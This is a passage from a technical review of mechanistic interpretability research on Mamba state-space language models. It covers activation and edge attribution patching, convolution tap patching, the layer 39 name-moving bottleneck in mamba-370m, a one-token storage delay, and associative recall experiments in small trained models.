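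The search does not show whether a layer in the final set relies on the convolution, the SSM, or both, because corrupting the convolution's input also corrupts the SSM that follows it. The patch also corrupts what the convolution passes on about the current token, so it disturbs some processing that involves no exchange between tokens.

The search also misses information that the two prompts share, because patching removes only what differs between them. Suppose a layer sends the final position information that the text contains a list of three people. It does so in both the clean and corrupted runs, so the patch replaces this information with an identical copy. Most positional information is the same in both prompts, so a layer that transmits it could be missing from every set.

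Once an early layer has brought two names together at one position, a later layer can compare them there without any further exchange between tokens. The later layer would then be absent from the set even though it compares the names. Because the search restores layers one at a time, it may also miss a smaller set of layers that are useful only together.

When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced layer 39's output with the corrupted version, only the replacement at the final position had an effect. Layer 39 therefore moves the information needed for the answer to the final token, and the layers after it turn it into a prediction. Layer 39's convolution appears to shift each name one position forward before the state stores it, so the convolution and the state need to be tested separately.

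### Scoring connections by position

To find which layers feed layer 39 and which use its output, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treated the model as a graph, because patching layers one at a time doesn't reveal these connections. An edge runs from the embedding and from each layer's output to the input of every later layer and to the model's final output, which makes 1,225 edges for 48 layers. Patching the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$ means subtracting layer $i$'s clean output from layer $j$'s input and adding layer $i$'s corrupted output.

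Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge. *Edge attribution patching*, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, estimates all the effects together from a gradient. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $o_{i,t}$ be the output of layer $i$ at position $t$, let $z_{j,t}$ be the input of layer $j$ there, and let $M$ be the metric. The estimated effect of the edge at that position is

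$$\text{score}_{i \to j,\,t} = \sum_d \left(o^{\text{corrupted}}_{i,t,d} - o^{\text{clean}}_{i,t,d}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_{j,t,d}}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vector. If the corruption would raise one entry by 0.5, and the metric falls by 2 for each unit of that entry, the entry contributes -1.

The usual version of the method also sums over positions, which gives one score per edge. A strong positive effect at one token can then cancel a negative effect at another. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead kept a separate score for each edge at each position. For a 20-token prompt, this increases the number of scores from 1,225 to 24,500.

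The estimate treats the model as linear between the clean and the corrupted activations, which can be inaccurate when the two are far apart. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso improved it by averaging the gradient over several intermediate steps, and five to ten are usually enough. The method can also fail with some metrics. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and so is every score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids this by using task-specific metrics, such as a logit difference.

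Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ranked the edges and looked for the smallest set that kept accuracy at 85 percent. In that set, almost every layer before 39 had an edge into layer 39 at each of the five name positions. At the final token, edges from layer 39 led to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and to the model's output. The set also contained edges from layer 39 at other positions, but cutting them all reduced accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent. Several layers between 28 and 35 also passed information about the names to one another, so layer 39 is a bottleneck in a larger circuit.

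All of these edges connect two layers at the same position, while movement between positions happens inside a layer. We can infer that layer 39 moves the names because its important inputs are at the names and its important outputs are at the end. In transformers, the movement between positions can be scored directly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) estimates how changing one token's key or value affects an attention head's output at a later token. A Mamba version would have to follow each token through the convolution and every later state update.

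In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found a similar bottleneck on a different task. They gave Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, random sequences in which token A is followed by token B once and A later recurs, so that the model should predict B. Just before the second A, they replaced one layer's recurrent state with its state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. They kept the change from spreading through the states of other layers. Replacing layer 17's state lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2 on average, while replacing any other layer's state lowered it by at most 2.2. The effect was about as large with 128 tokens between the two A's as with 8, so layer 17's state retained the information over that distance.

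### Factual recall and the outflow from a token

A bottleneck might occur only in short artificial prompts. Sharma and colleagues studied factual recall in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model should continue with "basketball". The corrupted prompt names Pelé instead, which changes the answer to "soccer". Sharma and colleagues replaced residual vectors in the corrupted run with those from the clean run, one layer and position at a time, and averaged the recovered probability of the original answer over 400 facts.

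Two regions had strong effects: the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and the later layers at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the vector at the prompt's last token did almost nothing up to layer 46 but restored the answer completely after that, so the answer reaches the end of the prompt at around that depth. The combined output of the convolution and SSM had a strong effect only in the later region, as expected if those layers fetch the fact from the subject's position.

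To test the exchange more directly, Sharma and colleagues blocked the information a token passes to later ones. In ten neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced the convolution's input at that token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured the change in the probability of the right answer on 700 facts. Blocking all the subject's tokens lowered the probability in the early layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of a name, and in layers 43 to 48. Blocking the words outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered it by up to 50 percent in the early and middle layers. Blocking only the subject's last token lowered it most around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model has assembled the name at that token by then.

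This procedure blocks a token's information from reaching all later tokens. If blocking the subject lowers the probability of the answer, the final token may depend on the subject directly, or it may depend on a word in between that uses the subject. Transformer researchers can separate these cases with attention knockout, which sets the attention from one token to another to zero and leaves all other pairs alone.

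### Cutting the link between two tokens

An SSM's output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so one can also delete the contribution of a single earlier token there. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to the deleted token. The convolution before the SSM copies part of each token's content into the next three positions, and the contributions from those positions remain. Subtracting the copies as well is difficult because a nonlinearity after the convolution mixes them with the content of other tokens.

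In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues used the simple deletion anyway and argue that it works well enough. They took 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as the owner of a company, and deleted contributions to the final token in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The main comparison included Mamba-1 (the original Mamba), Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a Mamba-1 model with 7 billion parameters) and the transformer GPT-2. In all of them, cutting the link from the subject to the final token lowered the probability of the right answer. The effect was largest at about 70 percent of the model's depth, or around layer 45 in a 64-layer model, which agrees with the range Sharma and colleagues found by a different method.

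GPT-2 depended on the relation words in its earliest layers, and the Mamba models in later ones. Blocking the first token affected GPT-2 but had little effect on the Mamba models. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, deleting the final token's contribution to its own output in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of how likely it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The result calls for caution about the method, since a deletion can evidently change the output in ways that have little to do with missing information.

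The leak through the convolution can also distort these results. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music". Deleting the contributions of those tokens leaves the contribution from "is", which may contain a copy of "Music", in which case the measured effect of the subject is too small. Because "is" counts as a relation word, deleting its contribution to measure the effect of relation words would remove some of the subject's information too. Part of the apparent dependence on relation words in the Mamba models could come from this overlap. The agreement on depth is more secure, because the deletion has its largest effect in similar layers despite the leak.

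Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's channels into thirds by how fast their learned parameters make them decay. Deleting the subject's contribution in the slowest third had almost the same effect as deleting it in all channels, while deleting it in the fastest third made little difference. This fits the formula for the cumulative decay, since a fast channel would have lost most of the subject's contribution by the final token. The ranking is only approximate because it leaves out the step sizes, which also affect the decay.

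The number of layers in each deletion also affects the results. Deleting the contribution in one layer may have no visible effect if neighbouring layers transmit the same information. A nine-layer deletion covers 37.5 percent of the smallest model's layers, which makes nearly every part of that model look important. When the deletions covered fewer layers, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

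### Gathering and aggregating

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) narrowed the search from layers to heads in larger models. A head in Mamba-2 is a group of channels that share a decay. Mamba-1 has no such groups, so the researchers treated each channel as a small head. Their main task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which the model must output the letter of the right option. A model can know the right option and still fail if it doesn't retrieve its letter from the prompt.

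They removed layers one by one from the end of each model. Scores on tests of knowledge fell steadily, but the MMLU score hardly changed until one particular layer was removed, then dropped sharply. They kept the model up to and including that layer, then removed individual layers from this shorter model. Two layers in each model were critical: layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba.

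The heads in these two layers divide the work. In the first, a gather head collects the content of each answer option at the option's last token, usually a line break. In the second, an aggregate head brings the relevant summary from there to the end of the prompt. Bick and colleagues kept only a few heads in the two layers and measured accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Heads kept in the two critical layers | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba |
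|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 29.8% | 25.0% |

The first row represents one gather head and two aggregate heads in Llamba-8B, and four channels of each kind out of 8,192 per layer in Falcon-Mamba. Bick and colleagues also restricted the gather heads to combining tokens within an option and the aggregate heads to using the options' last tokens. They report that accuracy held up, which supports their account of what the heads do.

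Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba-8B that SSMs can develop this arrangement without imitating a transformer. Llamba-8B was trained to imitate the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, whose critical heads are also in layers 16 and 17, so it may have inherited the arrangement.

Results from a shortened model can exaggerate how much the full model depends on a few heads. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 retrieval heads in the full Llamba-8B, its MMLU score fell only from 60.7 to 58.1 percent. Disabling 20 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score from 68.1 to 38.1 percent. They conclude that SSMs spread retrieval over many weaker heads. The full Llamba model evidently has substitutes for the disabled heads that the shortened one lacks. Their procedure can also miss critical layers that are far apart, and they recommend activation patching for such cases.

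In hybrid models, attention performs the second step. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads only at the final position and left every Mamba-2 layer intact. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70 percent. Patching only the recurrent layers of such a model would miss the main route by which information reaches the final token.

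### More than one set can pass the test

If disabling a set of components has a large and specific effect, that doesn't show it is the only set that would. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba heads whose step size rises sharply at boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected 254 heads that responded specifically to the start marker. Disabling these heads harmed predictions just after the start far more than disabling random sets of the same size. But a second set, selected by overall activation at the start marker, had at least as large an effect and shared only 13 heads with the first.

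This problem is less of a concern for Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's evidence on layer 39, because the greedy search, single-layer patching, layer removal and attribution scores all identify that layer. If other layers could replace it, removing it should have done less damage. The evidence for layer 15 is weaker. Layer 15 appears in every set from the greedy search and stands out in the attribution scores, but layer removal singled out only layers 0 and 39. Repeating the greedy search with layer 15 permanently corrupted would show whether other layers can replace it.

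## Telling the convolution apart from the recurrence inside a layer

Layer 39 of mamba-370m moves the names in a prompt to the final token, where the model needs them for its answer. The layer's recurrent state might store each name at the position where it occurs, or at a later position after the layer's convolution or an earlier layer has copied it there. Patching the layer's whole input or output can't separate these possibilities. Patching the combined output of the convolution and the SSM, as Sharma and colleagues did in Mamba-2.8b, can't either. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore patched the individual steps inside the layer.

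### Patching taps, SSM inputs and states

At each position, the convolution adds up four products per channel, one for each tap. Tap patching replaces one of these products, in every channel, with its value from the corrupted run. For the tap at offset -1 and position $t$, the replacement is

$$w_{e,-1}\,u^{\text{clean}}_{t-1,e} \;\longrightarrow\; w_{e,-1}\,u^{\text{corrupted}}_{t-1,e}$$

The other three products keep their clean values, and so does everything the layer computes at position $t-1$. In a prompt that begins "Friends Anna, Paul and Maria", patching the -1 tap at "and" corrupts only the copy that the convolution brings there from "Paul". If the answer changes, the model was using that copy.

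The next activation to patch is the SSM input $x_t$, the convolution's output after the nonlinearity. Patching it at one position shows whether the information enters the state there, but not which convolution tap supplied it. Patching the state $h_t$ replaces the layer's whole memory at that point in the text, so it shows from which token onward the memory contains the information.

Reading the taps directly from the weights would be simpler but less informative. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that the convolution's weights act together with the projections around them, and that many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A large tap at -1 therefore doesn't show that the channel carries names or that the model uses them.

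### Names enter the state one token late

The first sign of a shift in layer 39 came from comparing the layer's state with what is added to it. At each token $i$, the layer adds $\bar{B}_i x_i$ to its state, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso measured the cosine similarity between this addition and the state at every position. A high similarity at later positions suggests that the state has kept the addition. The additions that stood out came from the tokens directly after the names, such as the comma after "Anna". The same happened with entities other than people. The pattern varied with the name, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn against relying on it too heavily because the comparison involves no intervention.

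The plots also leave open which layer is responsible for the shift. An earlier layer might have copied "Anna" into the residual stream at the comma, in which case layer 39 would simply store what it found there. Or layer 39's own convolution might bring "Anna" to the comma. The two accounts predict effects at the same position but at different taps:

| How the name enters the state | Tap that should matter | Position of the tap's output |
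|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | The name |
| An earlier layer shifts it | 0 | The token after the name |
| Layer 39's convolution shifts it | -1 | The token after the name |

When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the taps one by one, the -1 tap at the token after the name had the large effect, so layer 39's convolution does the shifting.

A second experiment directly changed the SSM input at the token after a name. It used each name's average SSM input at that token, taken over 50 to 100 prompts. In a new prompt, it subtracted the original name's average and added a different name's. This changed the model's preferred name to the new one more than 95 percent of the time. The SSM input at the name's own position stayed the same, so the state can't depend much on a copy of the name stored there.

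An automated search, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), gave the same result. It removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal harms the model's performance on the task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave it separate connections for each tap, the gate and the SSM within every layer. The remaining circuit was 88 percent accurate on new prompts and again included the shift in layer 39. The search did not distinguish positions, so it confirms that the layer needs the tap but does not show where in the prompt.

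### From the state to the final token

The taps show how a name gets into the state. To see how long it stays there, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the state with the one from the corrupted run, one token position at a time. Replacing it at the changed name had no effect, but replacing it at any later token in the prompt did.

A one-token shift would produce this pattern. Suppose the clean prompt has "Paul" where the corrupted one has "Peter". Just after "Paul", the state does not yet contain the name, so replacing the state changes little, and the convolution then delivers the clean "Paul" at the next token. One token later, the state contains "Paul", and replacing it substitutes "Peter", which remains there until the model answers.

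The state patches also separate long-distance movement of information from local movement. In one prompt, the first name is at index 3 and the final token is at index 19. The convolution moves the name to index 4. A single convolution reaches back at most three tokens, so the state has to keep the name through the remaining 15 updates.

The state contains the names at every later token, but the output patches showed that the layer's output matters only at the last token. Cutting the layer's connections at other positions had done little harm. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these connections are mostly spurious or that other parts of the model compensate for their loss.

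The layer's equations allow it to output the names only at the end in two ways. The read vector $C_t$ depends on the current token and might retrieve the names only at a token such as "to". The gate also depends on the current token and might block the output elsewhere. Or the layer might output the names at many positions, and later layers might use them only at the last. The patches do not distinguish between these three cases.

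In this account, layer 39 moves the identity of a name without necessarily representing its position. Every name shifts by one token because the taps are the same throughout the text. The state after the comma contains "Anna", but these patches don't show that it also encodes that "Anna" came one token earlier or was the first name in the list.

### The tap at offset -3

Mamba's convolution is four positions wide, but in mamba-370m Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the tap at offset -3 is always zero, so the filter reaches only two tokens back. They attribute this to a likely bug in Mamba's training code but do not identify it, and no one appears to have published an explanation since. A bug is a reasonable guess because each channel has its own taps, and ordinary training would be unlikely to bring thousands of them to exactly zero.

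The missing tap reduces how far convolutions alone can carry information. The 39 layers before layer 39 could carry it 78 tokens instead of 117. This makes little difference in prompts of about 20 tokens, since ten layers are enough to cover the whole text.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the averaged SSM inputs for the last two names in a prompt, which are in the second sentence, are poor substitutes for those of the first three. One possible reason is that the convolution picks up the full stop before the second sentence and adds it to the stored name. This could happen for the fourth name, because the full stop is two tokens before the position where the name enters the state. It could not happen for the fifth name, which enters at "gave", where the three working taps receive "gave", the name and "and". Even a working -3 tap would land on the fourth name there, not the full stop.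 The third name enters at "went", where the taps receive "went", the name and "and". The convolution therefore gets almost the same pattern for the third and fifth names, so the information that separates them must come from an earlier layer.

### The same delay in an induction task

Wang and colleagues found a one-token delay in mamba-130m, which is about a third of the size. The delay occurs in layer 17, the bottleneck in their task, where the model sees token A followed by token B and must predict B when A recurs. Replacing layer 20's state had the second-largest effect at most distances between the two A's, but that effect shrank from 2.0 to 0.7 logits as the distance grew from 8 to 128 tokens.

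The study used path patching to find where B enters layer 17's state. Path patching replaces an activation but lets the change spread only along chosen routes, while all other activations keep their clean values. The first step was to patch the SSM input at individual positions, using a corrupted sequence with a different token in place of B. The second was to trace the important SSM input back through the convolution, changing B in one experiment and the first A in another.

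The table gives the average change in the logit of B. Each range covers five distances between the two A's, with 128 random sequences per condition.

| Patched activation in layer 17 | At A | At B | At the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSM input, B changed | 0.0 | 0.0 | -9.1 to -16.8 |
| Convolution input, B changed | 0.0 | -9.1 to -15.2 | -0.1 to 0.3 |
| Convolution input, A changed | -8.3 to -11.4 | -1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

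In the first row, the state receives all its useful information about B one token after B, rather than at B itself. Patching the SSM input two or three tokens after B changed the logit by at most about 0.5. The values at A in the first two rows must be zero because A comes before the changed token, so its activations are the same in both runs.

The other two rows show that the convolution uses information from both A and B. At the token after B, A is two tokens back and B is one token back, so by the layer's equation A arrives through the -2 tap and B through the -1 tap. The last column also rules out a shift by an earlier layer. If an earlier layer had copied B forward, the convolution's input at the token after B would have differed between the two runs, and patching it would have lowered the logit.

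Wang and colleagues also saw the delay in a version of the names task with two names instead of three, using prompts such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to". The SSM inputs that affected the answer were always at the tokens directly after the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found two-name prompts misleadingly easy, but the two studies agree on the timing of the shift.

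The circuit resembles the pair of attention heads that transformers use for induction, a previous-token head followed by an induction head. In mamba-130m, layer 17's convolution takes the place of the first head, and the state and its read take the place of the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, though they note that they haven't quantified the similarity.

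In the transformer circuit, a previous-token head moves information about A forward one position, to B. Layer 17 instead moves information about A forward two positions and information about B forward one, combining them at the token after B. It also combines and retrieves the pair in one layer, whereas the transformer needs two.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Neither group explains the delay. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave it to future work, and Wang and colleagues note that Mamba could in theory write B into the state without a delay.

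One candidate is the order of operations in the layer. The layer computes both the content it writes and the direction in which it writes it from the convolution's output. What token $t$ adds to the state of channel $e$ is

$$\bar{B}_{t,e}\,x_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e}\,(W_B\,x_t)\,x_{t,e}$$

The vector $W_B x_t$ acts like a key under which the layer stores content, and $x_{t,e}$ is part of that content. If $x_t$ contains both A and B, the layer can compute the key from A and the content from B, and so store B under A. A single layer could not do this if the key came from the current token alone, because B has not yet occurred when A is current, and once B arrives the key would come from B.

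Later versions of Mamba keep this arrangement. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) gives equations for a multi-head version in which one convolution followed by a nonlinearity produces the write vector, the read vector and the content. Only the step size bypasses the convolution.

The order of operations lets neighbouring tokens share a write, which follows from the equations. The claim that it also causes the delay is a weak inference, because the layer could already store the pair at B, where the 0 tap supplies B and the -1 tap supplies A. Koren and colleagues found this solution in a small one-layer Mamba trained on associative recall, which stored each pair at the value's position. The shared convolution can therefore explain why A and B enter the state together, but not why they enter one token late.

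However, the small model could not have learned the delay, because its convolution was two positions wide and a delayed pair needs taps at -1 and -2. Its result proves that the join doesn't require a delay, but a wider filter might still have learned one.

The delayed version also seems to need more channels. Without a delay, the layer needs two versions of each token, one at offset 0 for contents and queries and one at offset -1 for keys. With a delay, it needs three, at offset 0 for queries, -1 for contents and -2 for keys. Mamba's input projection produces twice as many channels as the residual stream has entries, enough for two full copies of a vector but not three. Three versions might still fit, since a trained layer may copy only part of each vector, but saving space is an unlikely reason for the delay.

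Another possible explanation is that waiting lets the layer use the next token. At the position after a name, the 0 tap supplies that token, which could affect the key, the content and the size of the step. This would be useful for names of several tokens. In the similarity plots of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, such names enter the state at their second token, where the convolution could combine the first two tokens and store them in one write. Because the taps are fixed, a layer that learned this from ordinary text would delay every name by one token. It would delay a one-token name even when only a comma follows, and a three-token name would enter the state before it was complete.

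This explanation is also an inference. The existing patches can't test it because the token after the name was the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing its contribution changed nothing. A direct test would change only that token, patch the 0 tap there, and check whether the model still retrieves the name as well.

Alternatively, the delay may have no benefit and persist because it does almost no harm. In the sequence A B A, the second A comes directly after B, so the layer must write the pair and retrieve it at the same token. It can do this because Mamba updates the state before reading it. It would miss only a token that directly follows itself. A delay of two tokens would fail on A B A, and it would need the -3 tap to include A in the pair.

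Chance might therefore largely determine whether training settles on no delay or a one-token delay. Two models have the same delay, which is some evidence against this, but they come from the same series and share developers and training data. Tap patching on Falcon-Mamba, which a different group trained, would be a more independent check.

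## Finding where a model joins a key to its value

Mamba-130m and mamba-370m both store information one token late, but they share developers and training data, and the width of their convolutions is fixed after training. Arora and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch, which let them vary the width of Mamba's convolution and compare Mamba with attention and with other recurrent designs on associative recall. In May 2025, they reported that Mamba retrieves answers directly, without induction. In the January 2026 version of their paper, after patching inside the layer, they classify its solution as induction.

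### Training and patching small models

Each text in the task consists of 32 key-value pairs, a divider and one of the keys. Keys and values come from separate vocabularies with 8,192 items in total. The pairings are random, so a model has to find that key's value in the text. The training set contained 100,032 texts, and the loss counted only the prediction of that value. The main models have two layers, numbered 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream from 16 to 256 and tried a range of learning rates at each width.

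To tell induction from direct retrieval, they corrupted the earlier occurrence of the queried key, which is the first C in this short text (the vertical bar is the divider):

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 | C

The experimenters next restored the clean vector at the input of layer 1, one position at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. What recovery implies depends on the position:

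| Restored position | What layer 0 has done | What layer 1 still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Value (the 3) | Copied the key to the value | Look up the pair and fetch the value |
| Query (the final C) | Fetched the answer | Pass the answer on |
| Key (the first C) | Nothing that the answer depends on | Link the key to the value and fetch the value |

The first row is induction across two layers. The other two are direct retrieval, one by layer 0 and the other by layer 1. If layer 0 joined C and 3 at a different position, such as F, and layer 1 looked the pair up there, none of the three patches would restore the answer. The corruption changes only the key, so the patches trace the key's path through the model, not the value's.

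### Recovery at the value or at the query

At width 256, attention answered every query correctly, and restoring the vector at the value recovered the answer completely. In Based, a recurrent design, recovery at the value was 98.5 percent. The first layer of Based in these models is a convolution three positions wide, and the second is a simplified form of attention with a fixed-size state. Mamba's accuracy was 91.25 percent, and its recovery was 90.3 percent at the query but only 5.4 percent at the value. In Mamba, the answer had already reached the final token by the end of layer 0.

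DeltaNet came close to Mamba in accuracy and also retrieved the answer directly. Hyena and H3, two older designs that combine long-range filters with multiplication between token vectors, retrieved it directly too, but both performed poorly on the task, with Hyena reaching only 29.69 percent. In the best Hyena and H3 models, layer 0 did the retrieval. In weaker ones, part of the recovery came from the key, so layer 1 did some of the retrieval. Mamba and Hyena recover at the same token despite their different accuracy, so the place of recovery is a poor guide to how well a model performs.

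If Mamba needs only layer 0 for this task, a one-layer model should be able to do it. Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models to check this. Mamba's accuracy rose to 96.25 percent and Hyena's to 31.56 percent, while attention and Based failed. In three-layer models, Mamba usually retrieved the answer in layer 0 and sometimes in the last layer, but never in the middle one.

Koren and colleagues found that retrieval was spread more evenly across layers in simplified multi-layer Mamba models. Accuracy depended on the number of layers multiplied by the state size per layer, as expected if every layer retrieved part of the answer and the residual stream added the parts together. Their models were close to the limit of what their states could hold, so training would favour using every layer, whereas a model with spare capacity can do the retrieval in one layer.

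The difference between Based and Mamba may come largely from how each model divides recall between its layers. Recall needs a local step that links C to 3 and a long-range step that brings the 3 to the query. Based has its short convolution in layer 0 and its long-range state in layer 1, so a pair that layer 0 joins has to pass through the residual stream between them, where the patch can detect it. Mamba, Hyena and H3 each combine both steps in a single layer, and none of them shows any sign of the pair between layers. Attention also splits the steps across two layers, but it has to, because one attention layer cannot perform both steps of induction.

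Attention also needs explicit positions to link a key to its value. Without position embeddings, its accuracy at width 256 fell from 100 to 5.62 percent. This drop is consistent with the limits of a single masked layer without positions. Arora and colleagues found that the recurrent models generally did worse with position embeddings.

### From a width of one to a width of two

Mamba did not learn the recall task without a convolution, or with one of width 1, which has a tap only for the current token and so moves no information between positions. Accuracy jumped at width 2, which adds a tap for the previous token, so reaching one token back is evidently enough to make the task learnable.

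The failure at width 1 comes from training, because a two-layer model could solve the task without a convolution. Keys and values have separate vocabularies, so layer 0 could carry the key C to the position of its value, 3, using only its recurrent state, as in the construction of Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn. Layer 1 could then look up the pair.

Other groups disagree on how hard it is to train a model without the convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto succeeded by carefully tuning the learning rate, but Boesch and Wee (2026) found in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* that tuning did not close the gap in a small model similar to Mamba-2.

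### The convolution carries the key to the next key

Patching between layers had shown that the whole solution was inside layer 0, and the width experiments suggested that the layer's convolution was essential. Arora and colleagues then patched inside the layer. In nine trained models that could do the task, the convolution carried information about the key to the next key. In the example, information about C arrives at F, two tokens later. In one model, the convolution carried information about the key to its value.

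As in mamba-130m, the taps at -2 and -1 can deliver C and 3 together to F, the token after the pair. The patch tracks only the key. But to store 3 under C in one write at F, the recurrence needs the 3 there too, and Arora and colleagues describe both as moving there. For the last pair in a text, the next token is the divider.

This is the same one-token delay seen in the pretrained models, and finding it here weakens two possible explanations for it. Multi-token names can't be the reason, since every key and value in this task is a single token. The layer also gains nothing by waiting to see the next token, which is an unrelated key. Pure chance looks less likely too. If each model had settled on the value or the next key at random with equal probability, the chance of at least nine of ten choosing the next key would be about 1 percent. The ten models share their code and their task, so they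 are not independent samples, but something in the architecture or its training seems to favour the delay.

### Whether this counts as induction

Arora and colleagues define induction as first storing the link between a key and its value, and later using it to answer the query. They call the route through the next key unusual but argue that it meets this definition. In the first version of the paper, they looked for the link at the value, between the layers, and took its absence there as evidence that Mamba computes the association only at the end of the text, but that test could not detect a link made inside layer 0.

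The way a recurrent layer works supports the later conclusion. When the layer reads C and 3, it has no information about which key will be queried. When the query arrives, the layer has only its state and the last few tokens. Any of the 32 keys could be the query, so the state must already contain the information needed to answer for all of them. Koren and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a minimum size for the state. With 32 pairs and 4,096 possible values, the state must retain about 32 × 12 = 384 bits to answer nearly every query correctly. Storing only a list of the values would not be enough, because the model would have to guess which of the 32 belonged to the queried key.

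The patches inside layer 0 suggest that the convolution brings the key's content to a nearby token, so the model needs no position index to link the key to its value. In principle, the state could instead record that C was the third token and 3 the fourth, and match the two positions only when the query arrives. That method would be more complicated and would require the model to store absolute position.

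Mamba's solution still differs from a transformer's. A transformer leaves the joined pair in the residual stream at the value's position, where any later layer can use it, and keeps a separate vector for every token. Mamba keeps the pair inside one layer, in a state that all the pairs share. The first version of the paper cites a proof that retrieval from such a state has a lower capacity than attention-based induction as texts grow longer. That limit follows from the state's fixed size, so it applies to Mamba however its solution is classified.

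### What a model with a width of two must do

A convolution of width 2 cannot carry C to F, so it cannot use the route that nine of the ten models use. Width 2 is still enough for the task, because the convolution can join the key and value at the value's position.

Koren and colleagues work out this solution for a simplified one-layer Mamba without decay, gate or nonlinearity. Let $e_t$ be a vector that represents token $t$. The convolution supplies both $e_{t-1}$ and $e_t$. The layer stores $e_t$ under the key $e_{t-1}$ and uses $e_t$ as its query, which gives the output

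$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau \,\langle e_{\tau-1},\, e_t \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. If each token's direction is perpendicular to every other token's, the dot product is 1 when the token before $\tau$ is the same as the current one and 0 otherwise. At the final C, the only earlier token that directly follows a C is 3, so the sum equals the vector for 3.

A realistic model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can only be roughly perpendicular, and each of the other pairs adds a little noise. For reliable recall, the layer's state size times the embedding width must grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

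To check that trained models use this solution, Koren and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices along each path through the layer instead of reading the convolution's weights directly. The trained layer compared the query almost exclusively with the token before each stored token, and its output came almost entirely from the stored token.

With two layers, a model with a width of 2 could solve the task in other ways. Layer 0 could copy C to the 3 and leave the lookup to layer 1. Restoring layer 1's input at the value would then recover the answer. If layer 1 did everything, restoring its input at the key would recover the answer instead. A patch between layers can distinguish these solutions from one that lies wholly inside layer 0, but it would not show where inside layer 0 the join happens, because joining at the value and joining at the next key both lead to recovery at the query.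 Separating those two cases requires patching the convolution's output at each of the two positions, as Arora and colleagues did in the working models.

### When the key and value are not adjacent

A convolution can easily join a key and value that are always adjacent, because a fixed tap covers that distance. In ordinary text the distance varies. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to link "chicken" to "John". The model should make the same link if the text says that John decided to have chicken, which puts the two words further apart.

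Their second task, associative treecall, produces this kind of variation with an artificial grammar. Each rule replaces a symbol with a short sequence that ends in a word, and that word is the parent of the rest of the sequence. If one rule turns X into "a Y b" and another turns Y into "c d", the result is "a c d b". Here b is the parent of a and d, and d is the parent of c. Given a word as the query, the model must name its parent. The answer for c is the next token, and the answer for a is three tokens away. In the main experiments, the grammar had 20 words and sequences of at most five symbols.

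Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Patching gave broadly the same classification as before, with recovery at the value for attention and Based, and at the query or the key for Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena and H3. The contrasts are less sharp because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others, so a model can often predict the parent without using the text. The probability of the right answer therefore stays well above zero even after the key is corrupted.

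More surprisingly, Mamba still reached 93.4 percent here at width 256 without its convolution, even though removing it had prevented Mamba from learning the task on adjacent pairs. That is below the full Mamba model but slightly above Based, at 92.2 percent. Recovery also moved from the query to the value. This version of Mamba had learned two-layer induction, in which layer 0 brings the key to its parent and layer 1 looks up the pair.

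In these models, only the recurrent state can carry information between tokens, so layer 0's state must have carried the key to the value over distances that vary from pair to pair. In "a c d b", for example, the state must still hold a when b arrives, after the pair c d. This is direct evidence that training can produce a recurrent substitute for the convolution. Removing the convolution therefore changed how the model solves the task, so the retrained model is weak evidence about the mechanism in the original.

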